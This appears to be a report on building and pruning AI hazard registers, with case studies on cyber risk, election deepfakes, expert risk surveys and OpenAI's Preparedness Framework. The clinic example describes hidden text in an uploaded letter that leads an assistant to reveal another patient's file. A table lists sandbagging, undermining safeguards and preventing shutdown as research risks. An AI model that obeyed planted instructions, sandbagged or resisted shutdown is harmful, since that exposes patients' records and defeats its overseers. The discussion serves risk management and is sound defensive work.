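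The July rating comes from Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), and the two test scores come from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. The biological entry went from "not yet" to a High rating in three months. In cybersecurity, OpenAI took under 16 months to go from ruling out severe risk to being unable to rule out its highest level, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). An annual review of deleted entries could easily have come too late.

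These hazards were premature, not spurious, and someone could have recognised this in April 2025. The steps from a capable model to a serious attack were already clear. Only a more capable model was missing, and several companies were spending heavily to build one. Tests could measure how close existing models were to that capability.

As the evidence grew, the response took much more time and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The evidence about Astra was one reason for these steps, and a separate security incident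 involving Hugging Face was another.

Buying full safeguards in April 2025 would have made little sense, because the models could not yet do the harm. Suppose an attack would cause $200 billion of damage, and full safeguards would cost $400 million and avert 1% of that damage. They are worth buying only once the probability of an attack reaches 20%. A yearly round of tests for $2 million is worth paying for much earlier, because it shows when the probability has risen. Keeping a premature hazard on a list can therefore be cheap, as long as the entry calls for tests and not yet for full safeguards.

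### The election deepfakes that fell short

Other AI hazards have done much less harm than forecast. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was amplifying content that "could destabilize societies". Some commentators expected deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) to disrupt that year's elections. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), the US presidential race was supposed to be the "first AI election".

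In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a database WIRED compiled from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. Ordinary "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly edited videos, were seven times as common as AI content in one collection of false claims about the US election.

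The most famous deception was a phone message that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. It took 20 minutes and $1 to make, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The consultant who ordered it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated it on that scale. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of the main false stories before election day, one about immigrants eating pets and the other about hurricane relief.

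This evidence has gaps. A database of known cases leaves out deepfakes that nobody detected or reported, and another list had 133 entries for roughly the same period. A count of fakes also can't measure how many votes they changed. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, so they were partly evaluating their own forecast. People may also have averted some of the harm by taking the warnings seriously. Google and OpenAI, for instance, stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the US campaign.

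The 2026 US midterm elections provided a harder test, because campaigns used far more AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-made ads by May. In *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), it reported at least 164 by early September, at a cost of just under $80 million. By October, the count was 220 ads and spending had passed $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project regards these figures as undercounts.

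The ads had no obvious effect on the results. Republican groups had made about 80% of the AI content by mid-October (Amos, *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, 2026), and their party lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas. Javaid's NPR report, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), gives the general verdict in its title. A shift of one or two points could still have gone unnoticed in an election with such a large swing. Many of these ads were also ordinary attack ads made with new tools, which are a different hazard from a secret forgery on the eve of a vote.

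Whether the hazard is spurious or merely early depends on what was missing. For cyberattacks, it was a more capable model. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that better technology will not be enough for deepfakes, because the hard part is getting false content in front of people who might change their minds. People who seek out a false story usually agree with it already and will accept a crude fake. People had similar fears about AI text in 2019 and 2023, and about retouched photographs more than a century ago. This explanation fits both elections. Better targeting could weaken it, and Javaid's *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026) reports that data gathered during the midterms will help campaigns aim future ads at very specific audiences.

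Failed forecasts should lower p, though not to zero. Suppose an editor began 2024 believing there was a 50% chance that deepfakes could swing national elections. If they could, the editor would expect a visible effect in 60% of major elections, and if they couldn't, an apparent effect in 5%. After two major elections with no apparent effect, the probability falls to about 15%. An election authority has so much at stake that the entry would still easily pass its keep-or-drop rule, though the entry was never in scope for a company that sells accounting software.

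The authority should still narrow the entry to something its staff can prepare for, such as "a cloned voice tells voters that polling day has moved". If staff later move the broader claim off the working list, they can write down what would bring it back, such as a close result that investigators trace to a forgery. Financial scams are a more pressing concern for a company whose product clones voices. Four of the 78 cases in the same database were scams that used fake videos of politicians, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a more convincing fake could well do more harm in such cases.

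## Merging, screening and ranking the entries

An audit of a sample can show that most of a register is surplus, but someone then has to decide what to do with each entry. It is safer to rewrite the entries and then merge duplicates before checking which are out of scope, unfounded or impossible to act on. An editor who starts by deleting whatever looks weak will judge the same hazard several times in different words, and may discard the only copy that explains how the harm comes about. Ranking comes last and is the hardest step, because the most common scoring methods are bad at separating one serious hazard from another.

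### From 240 entries to 60

Suppose the invented register from the audit example belongs to a company whose AI assistant answers patients' messages for medical clinics. The full review happens to find exactly what the sample predicted. (A real review would differ somewhat.)

| Step | Entries that leave | Where they go | Entries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates | 84 | Under the entry that replaces them | 156 |
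| Reassign out-of-scope entries | 36 | To an owner elsewhere | 120 |
| Screen for a credible path | 24 | To an archive, with the reason | 96 |
| Screen for a possible action | 36 | To a watch list | 60 |
| Rank | 0 | 12 of the 60 get priority | 60 |

The company erases none of the 180 entries that leave the register, so it can reverse any of these decisions.

Before changing anything, the team writes down who will use the register and what they will decide with it. Here, a release board meets every quarter to decide whether the next version of the assistant can go to clinics and what the engineers have to fix first. The engineers need far more detail than the board. In *Keep it simple*, an article about cyber risk in financial firms, Freund recommends separate lists for IT staff and the rest of the business. A shared classification links each broad entry for senior managers to the detailed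 ones.

### Rewriting the entries

The team then rewrites every entry in four parts: the source of the harm, the path from source to harm, the harm itself and the people affected.

| Original entry | Source | Path | Harm | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hallucination" | The assistant makes up a dose | A parent follows it without asking a pharmacist | Overdose | A child |
| "Lack of human oversight" | The assistant replies without review | It mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, and nobody at the clinic reads the exchange | Late treatment | The patient |

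Freund objects to entries that begin with "Lack of…" or "Missing…", because they describe a missing safeguard but leave out the loss that would follow. By contrast, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue for general-purpose AI by Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), counts an inadequate safeguard as a possible source of risk. The four-part form works with either view, because a missing safeguard can go in the source column as long as someone can fill in the other three columns.

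*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a similar form for much larger hazards. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin then maps the steps between hazard and consequence as a flowchart, which helps people find measures that would interrupt a particular scenario. A register's editor should be able to describe these steps in a sentence or two for each entry, but doesn't need to draw a flowchart for every one.

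If nobody can describe the path, the team should leave that part blank for now, because another copy of the entry may include it. A language model can draft the rewrites, but someone has to check them, since the model may supply a plausible path where none exists. At 15 minutes an entry, rewriting the register takes 60 hours, but it makes every later step faster.

### Merging, and a merge that goes wrong

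Two entries should be merged if they share a path to harm and a response. "Hallucinated medication advice" and "assistant gives a child the wrong dose" might both mean that the assistant invents a dose and a parent trusts it, and the company would respond to both by checking doses against a drug database. The merged entry keeps links to the original wording, authors and dates, so anyone who disagrees can undo the merge.

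A register of 240 entries contains 28,680 possible pairs, too many to compare by hand. Once every entry names a harm, the team can sort by harm and compare entries within each group. Eight groups of 30 would leave 3,480 pairs, and software can pick out the most likely matches. The team should also compare each new candidate with the merged entry's written path, not just with the last entry merged into it. Otherwise the team may merge "wrong dose for a child" with "wrong dose for an adult", then with "wrong advice about stopping a drug", and finally with "fails to tell a patient to call an ambulance", which a drug database would not help prevent.

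Entries that share a harm are the easiest to merge by mistake. In both of the following cases, someone reads medical records they should not see.

| | Hidden instructions | Copied conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The assistant can open every patient's file | Engineers test new versions on real messages |
| Path | A patient uploads a letter with hidden text that tells the assistant to reveal another patient's file | An engineer copies the messages into a database that outside contractors can open |
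| Safeguard | Restrict the assistant to the current patient's file | Remove names and limit access to the database |
| Owner | Product engineers | Data manager |

Suppose an editor merges these entries as "patient records leak" and gives the new entry to the product engineers. They restrict the assistant's access, confirm that the hidden instructions no longer work and close the entry. Contractors can still read the copied messages, but there is no longer an open entry in the register to prompt anyone to check.

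Freund gives a similar example from accounting. Ransomware and a malicious employee can both disable a company's main accounting systems and cause it to miss a regulatory filing, but each requires different controls. Freund would combine them for senior managers as "Unavailability of critical accounting applications" and keep them separate for the security staff. The clinic company could likewise show its board one line about leaked records, with two entries underneath. Before merging two entries, the editor can ask whether finishing the work on one would justify closing the other. If not, the entries should stay separate.

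Merging before screening also makes it less likely that a reviewer will archive a real hazard after seeing only its worst copy. One copy may describe the path well, while another links to an incident.

### Moving entries off the register

Of the 156 merged entries, 36 concern something other than the assistant. One is about bias in the company's software for screening job applicants, so it should go to the head of recruitment. Some may concern the underlying language model, which the company buys from another developer. These should go to the employee who deals with that developer and can ask what it has done about the hazards. The editor keeps each of the 36 entries until its new owner has accepted it, because a hazard emailed to a shared inbox could be forgotten.

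The team screens the remaining 120 entries for a credible path to harm, which is also one of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk. Anyone who wants to archive an entry has to name the step that can't happen. For example, "assistant changes a patient's prescription" fails if the assistant has no connection to the prescribing system. If the company plans to connect them next year, the entry belongs on the watch list. Calling an entry far-fetched isn't enough to archive it, because that doesn't identify a step anyone could check.

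Finally, for each of the other 96 entries, the team asks what someone would do differently this quarter because of it. Designing a missing test or asking a supplier for information counts as an action. If nobody can suggest anything worth doing yet, the entry goes to the watch list. In doubtful cases, the team can apply the keep-or-drop rule.

### Scoring grids

The 60 remaining entries should each have an owner, but the company can't work on them all at once. Most organisations would rank them with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Reviewers rate each hazard on both scales, and the cell where the ratings meet gives its priority, often shown as a colour from green to red.

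A single cell of a risk matrix can contain very different hazards. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order, especially when the severe ones are rare and the common ones are mild. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and a hazard's likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. The matrix then ranks a hazard that is high on one scale above a hazard that is high on neither, even though the first has the lower risk (likelihood times severity).

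| | Likelihood | Severity | Cell | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 0.05 (low) | 0.70 (high) | Medium | 0.035 |
| Hazard B | 0.375 (low) | 0.375 (low) | Low | 0.141 |

Hazard A gets the higher priority, even though hazard B has four times the expected harm. In this example, every hazard in a medium cell has a lower expected harm than every hazard in the low cell, so a company would do better by choosing at random than by following these priorities. Severe hazards are often rarer than mild ones, partly because people have already worked to prevent them.

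Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81), as Cox's argument requires. The "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, from 0.003 to 3. But the matrix ranked the medium risks above the low ones, and the researchers found a reversal only after adding hypothetical infections that fitted the same trend. They advise using a matrix to inform decisions, not to make them. The test was fairly easy, since none of the real infections ranked above medium, and the researchers had to assign the severity scores themselves.

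People's ratings make the problem worse because they tend to cluster. The risk consultant Douglas Hubbard found that 75% of answers on five-point scales were a 3 or a 4, according to *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009). If the clinic company's reviewers rated likelihood and severity this way, and the two ratings were independent, about 34 of the 60 entries would fall in four of the grid's 25 cells, so the company could not use the grid to pick 12 priorities. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, includes this "centering bias" among the known deficiencies of risk matrices in the oil industry.

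Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, suggest replacing overall guesses about AI risks with 64 factors that people can observe. To assess the risk of a biased decision, for example, a team would record whether anyone has tested for bias, how varied the affected population is and how often such incidents have happened before. Two reviewers are more likely to agree on those facts than on whether a risk is a 3 or a 4. But someone still has to decide how much each fact should count, and adding up the answers can hide one alarming fact among many reassuring ones. Murphy and Matthews also point out that teams have an incentive to rate their own risks as manageable, because a high rating may delay a release. Some reviewers should therefore come from outside the product team.

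### The survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to rank AI risks. It is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

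The experts judged the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Each expert rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy.

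They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address them. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Even with mitigations, they gave all 24 at least a 5% chance. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 to 5.

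| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

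Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations.

In a separate forced-choice question, all 272 experts saw all 24 risks and could pick up to three that concerned them most over the next five years, without ranking them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 8th on this question but 20th by severity.

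### Why so many risks scored so high

One possible explanation is that AI does pose many grave risks. The experts had relevant experience and time to reconsider after reading other people's objections, and even the low end of the interval for dangerous capabilities is 16.9%. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. However, Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. If the same events accounted for all 18 figures, the combined chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure.

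The categories overlap, so the same events could easily account for several figures. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could belong to both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". "Competitive dynamics" describes a race between developers that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems, so any catastrophe it caused would probably count under another heading too. In the four-part form, the race is a source and the biological attack is a harm. The study's supplement describes the categories as mutually exclusive by design, but these examples better fit the main text, which says that the MIT team assigned each risk to its most relevant category without treating the categories as exclusive.

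The ratings also fail to separate some of the risks. The top five differ by only 0.05 on the severity scale, and the intervals for their chances of catastrophe overlap. Averaging the five severity levels hides enormous differences, because "substantial" means up to 99 deaths and "catastrophic" means more than a million. If an expert moves 10 percentage points of probability from "substantial" to "catastrophic", average severity rises by 0.2, but the expected number of deaths rises by about 100,000 or more. The chance of catastrophe is therefore more informative. It differs by more than four percentage points between weapons and competitive dynamics, which have the same average severity.

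Averaging across experts can mislead too. If nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and a tenth put it at 80%, the average is almost 10%, a figure none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

The definition of catastrophe may have raised some figures. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, from deaths to loss of privacy, and the researchers accept that catastrophic harm of one kind may be worse than catastrophic harm of another. In a published comment, one expert treats losses of $20 billion a year as catastrophic, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years, and argues that scams worldwide already cost far more. By that reading, there would be a catastrophe if today's fraud simply continued, but most people would not understand a 10% chance of catastrophe that way.

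Saeri and colleagues give several other reasons for caution:

- The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes.
- Worried people may have been more likely to volunteer, and experts rated the areas they worked on.
- They chose 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it.
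- Experts may have imagined different policies when they rated "pragmatic mitigations".
- The severity scale had no place for harm to AI systems, so the low ratings for AI welfare don't show that experts consider it unimportant.
- The survey did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

They also describe the results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". A tenfold error could mean that a 10% chance is really 1%.

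The study is good evidence that many specialists consider several kinds of AI catastrophe plausible within five years. It is much weaker evidence for the order of the 18 risks or for treating them as separate dangers. A company could use it to check that its register covers the risks with the highest chances of catastrophe, but the difference between 3.49 and 3.47 is too small to justify giving competitive dynamics priority over power centralisation.

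### What forced choice adds

Rating 24 risks one at a time lets an expert call all of them severe. Choosing three means leaving out at least 21, which is closer to the decision a manager with a limited budget has to make. If each expert had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen any given risk. About twice that share chose the weapons and cyberattacks risk, so the experts did share some priorities. Still, nearly three-quarters of them left even this risk out.

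Forced-choice results also depend on how the list is divided. "Disinformation and influence", picked by 22.1% of experts, overlaps with "loss of consensus reality", picked by 21.6%. Depending on how many experts picked both, a combined category would have had between 22.1% and 43.7%, perhaps enough for first place. Listing the same hazard three times in a register would split that hazard's votes in the same way, which is another reason to merge entries before ranking them.

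A vote can't show whether the winners are dangerous, either, since reviewers of a list of trivial hazards would still pick a top three. The expert survey avoids this problem by asking about severity and top concerns separately. The difference between its two rankings of overreliance is hard to interpret, however, because only the 111 experts who reported knowing about overreliance were eligible to rate its severity, while all 272 could choose it as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have picked risks that were prominent in their minds, or considered harms that the severity scale missed. Since the data are public, other researchers could compare the answers of experts who responded to both questions.

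### Evidence of actual harm

Software security has a ranking method that depends less on opinion. A vulnerability that becomes public usually receives a number in a shared catalogue called CVE, which lists far more than any organisation can fix at once. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, therefore keeps a much shorter list of known exploited vulnerabilities, or KEV. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 order that required federal agencies to fix the flaws on that list, cited a study in which attackers had used fewer than 4% of known vulnerabilities.

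According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw joins the list only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update or disconnecting the product. Failed attacks count, including those on decoy computers that defenders set up as traps, but a researcher's demonstration that an attack is possible does not. A hazard register could similarly distinguish near misses with real users from failures that testers provoked.

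The KEV list had 1,807 entries on 30 November 2026, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Catalog Comparison & Coverage*. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports 324 additions in 2026 up to 27 November, a 45% increase over 2025.

Evidence of harm can come years late. On 26 August 2026, CISA added six vulnerabilities to its catalogue, two of which had been public for eleven years (ComplianceHub, 2026). A company that archived every hazard after five years without evidence of harm would already have archived both. CISA's catalogue is also incomplete, since European and Luxembourg-based catalogues contain 25 vulnerabilities that it does not. Outsiders can't always check the evidence either. SecurityWeek could find no public report of an attack for some entries, although CISA told the magazine that attackers had exploited them all.

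A short list doesn't guarantee action. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the list, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose to 43 days, according to Verizon figures quoted by CyberScoop.

CISA now relies less on past attacks. In June 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to set their deadlines by risk (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). In September it ended its weekly vulnerability bulletin (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*). The order uses four questions, which the Taiwanese news site iThome lists (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). The right-hand column adapts them to the clinic assistant.

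| CISA's question | Question for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Can people reach the system from the internet? | Can any patient trigger the failure? |
| Is the flaw on the KEV list? | Has this harm, or a near miss, happened in a similar product? |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | Could the failure affect many patients before anyone notices? |
| Would an attacker gain partial or total control? | Could a single failure cause death or serious injury? |

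An agency has to fix the flaw within 3, 14 or 60 days, or at the next upgrade, depending on the answers. At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1% of vulnerabilities needed fixing within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade (CyberScoop). These questions separated urgent problems from the rest far better than the severity ratings separated AI risks, partly because each question has a factual answer, while an expert rating an AI risk has to predict five years of events.

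A record of past attacks can't show which flaw attackers will use next, but the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that they will exploit a given vulnerability within 30 days, as 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* notes. EPSS is a statistical model from FIRST, an association of security-response teams. A security team can use it to find likely targets before they reach the KEV list.

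EPSS covers likelihood only, so a flaw in a hospital's ventilators and one in its canteen menu software could have the same score. The 30-day period can also make a lasting danger look small. A flaw with a steady 2% chance of exploitation each month has about a 22% chance over a year. The main obstacle to using a model of this kind for AI hazards is a lack of data, because it needs many recorded attacks. The 869 AI incidents discussed earlier cover every kind of harm, which leaves too few of any one kind to estimate a monthly probability. Software flaws also resemble one another much more than AI hazards do, so past attacks are a better guide to future ones for software than for AI.

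### Choosing the twelve priorities

If the clinic company ranked its register by incidents alone, it would neglect new and rare hazards, including those of a feature that no patient has used yet. Severity ratings and votes can cover such hazards, though they depend more on the judgement of whoever takes part. The company can combine the three methods by dividing up its 12 places:

1. Five go to hazards that have already caused harm or near misses in similar products and that any patient could trigger.
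2. Three go to hazards with no incidents but very severe consequences, chosen by how much loss the available work would prevent.
3. Four go to a vote. Each reviewer privately picks four of the remaining entries before any discussion, and the team counts the votes.

The split of five, three and four places is a judgement, and a company with a new kind of product should reserve more places for hazards without incidents. If six entries qualify for the first five places, the four questions adapted from CISA can help decide between them. A matrix may still help start a discussion, as long as nobody treats its colours as the answer.

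The other 48 entries keep their owners and stay on the register. If the release board has two hours and spends one of them on the 12 priorities, it has five minutes for each priority and 75 seconds for each other entry.

A global ranking can't replace this work, because the most serious risks for the world may not be the most serious for a particular product. Overreliance came 20th of 24 by severity in the expert survey, but the same experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to it. Overreliance could easily belong among the twelve for a company whose assistant drafts replies that tired clinic staff approve without reading.

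## What happened when AI risk lists were cut

In the spring of 2025, two influential lists of AI risks got shorter. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards and demoted several other hazards. A month earlier, the experts drafting a European Union code for the most capable AI models had cut their list to four named risks and made the others optional. Some of the removed hazards have since returned. Nobody measured harm before and after either cut, so the evidence is limited to what companies did next, such as whether they ran a test or required a safeguard.

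### OpenAI's five criteria

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and "model autonomy", a model's ability to act without human help. OpenAI sets written thresholds and tests for each tracked risk, and a model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards. Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked a risk only if it meets five criteria. The examples on the right are invented.

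| Criterion | What it requires | A hazard that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the AI capability to severe harm | A spell-checker shuts down a power station |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Chatbots gradually make people less curious |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A shop's chatbot promises the wrong refund |
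| Net new | An outcome that people could not achieve with the tools of 2021 at that scale or cost | A chatbot explains how to start a forest fire |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Bad AI advice slowly raises firms' costs until they stop using it |

OpenAI says it set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls the result "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". That is a good reason when attention is scarce. But the keep-or-drop rule also needs the share of the loss that work on a hazard would avert, and OpenAI's five criteria leave this out. They can therefore admit risks that OpenAI can do little about and exclude ones it could easily reduce.

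"Plausible" is the safest of the five. It removes spurious hazards but doesn't require any past incidents, so a premature hazard can pass.

The "severe" criterion is based on deaths, injuries and financial losses. A foreign government that used AI to swing an election might cause no measurable harm of these kinds, so the criterion is poorly suited to capturing one of the main fears about persuasion.

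Whether an entry passes the "net new" test depends on its wording. "AI writes false political stories" fails because people could already do that cheaply in 2021. "AI holds a separate, tailored argument with each of a million voters" could pass because that would have taken a huge number of canvassers in 2021.

The "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion reflects that people can often correct a slow harm once they notice it, but it does not account for how long the correction takes. If doctors lost diagnostic skill over five years and retraining them took ten, the harm would be remediable in principle but still very serious.

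### Whether "measurable" drops hazards that are hard to measure

The measurability criterion requires only that OpenAI be able to "construct or adopt" a test, so a hazard with no test yet can pass if someone could build one. OpenAI still demoted hazards because they were hard to measure. It moved them to the research categories, a second group for risks that might be severe but don't yet meet the criteria.

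| Hazard | 2023 framework | April 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI self-improvement | Part of model autonomy | Tracked |
| Long-range autonomy | Part of model autonomy | Research |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Part of model autonomy | Research |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research |
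| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) | No category | Research |
| Undermining safeguards | No category | Research |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed |

OpenAI cut its tracked categories from four to three, but the total, including research categories, doubled to eight. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) presented the research categories as an addition, since they cover questions such as whether a model can hide its abilities or prevent a shutdown. OpenAI had shortened its working list and lengthened its catalogue, which is roughly what earlier sections recommend. The result depends on what happens to hazards in the research categories.

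OpenAI gave one good reason and one weak one for demoting the nuclear entry. It points out that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply, so the hazard is less likely. It also says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, but this is a weak reason because it makes the hazard harder to test and no less dangerous.

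For autonomy, OpenAI's reason was that its threat models (accounts of how a capability would lead to harm) were not mature enough. It promised to develop them, invest in tests and review the evidence periodically. OpenAI still gave these hazards some attention but no longer set thresholds for them.

The demand for measurement also improved one entry. "Model autonomy" had combined several abilities that need different tests. Once OpenAI separated self-improvement, it could give that hazard concrete thresholds. A model rates High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against how they worked in 2024. It rates Critical if, for example, it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. People now know what to look for, though they can still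 argue over whether a model has reached either level.

### The case for and against removing persuasion

OpenAI did not even make persuasion a research category. It says persuasion doesn't fit the criteria and refers to its definition of severe harm, but doesn't specify which criteria persuasion fails. OpenAI had already been measuring persuasion, so measurability was probably not the main problem. It had compared its models' arguments with replies people wrote on a Reddit debating forum, and in 2024 it rated GPT-4o's written persuasion as borderline "medium".

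OpenAI's second reason is that many of the problems need a response from society as a whole. It said it would handle its own part through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It was also supporting state laws and a technical standard for labelling the origin of content. In the terms of the clinic company's review, OpenAI reassigned the entry to other owners.

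The strongest argument for the change is that a persuasion campaign is easier to detect after a model's release than in a laboratory. A test before release can show that a model writes convincing arguments, but that skill also has honest uses, such as speechwriting. After release, investigators can look for signs of a covert operation, such as hundreds of accounts run by one group. The old rating had also made little difference. Persuasion had never rated higher than "medium", and OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels in the same update because they had played no part in its operations.

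But under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could not release a model whose risk in the old category stayed above medium after safeguards, and the new arrangement has no such rule. The category's most extreme threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. A ban on political campaigning does not commit the company to test for that ability or to withhold a model that has it.

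Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made this case in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calling the removal of persuasion the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". He accepts that society has to respond too, but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from doing its share. The persuasion category had also been a strength of the first version, since other companies' frameworks lacked it. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detected political deepfakes, told Fortune that the change was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming.

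*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review by a critic of OpenAI's safety policies in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, credits the new version with fixing a "deeply confused" approach to misuse and treats the change to the research categories as less central. A framework can get better at managing the risks it still covers even if it wrongly drops another.

### What researchers have learned about AI persuasion since

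Etzioni was right that the models were persuasive. In May 2025, Salvi and colleagues published an experiment in which 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where they were not equally persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues reported a much larger study in *Science* that December. Almost 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A month later, more than a third of the change in opinion remained.

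In the same month, Lin and colleagues published experiments on real elections. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects were about 10 points.

These results show that researchers can measure whether a model changes minds, by how much and for how long. But such tests are slow and expensive because they need thousands of people, and OpenAI wanted automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases.

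These studies don't settle whether the harm is severe. The participants had agreed to talk to an AI about politics, and most voters never would. Suppose 2% of the electorate talks to a campaign's chatbot, and it changes the vote of 3% of them. Then 0.06% of voters switch, which changes the margin by 0.12 percentage points. That could decide a very close race but not a typical one. The lack of any visible effect from AI advertising in the 2026 US midterms also suggests that the harm is limited, although a video advert is a weaker test than a conversation.

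The effect would be larger if the persuasion came from a product people already used every day. The company that runs the product would then be best placed to prevent it. A better entry than "persuasion" might therefore be "an assistant with millions of users steers them towards one candidate", which a company can test for before each release.

### Manipulation returns to the list

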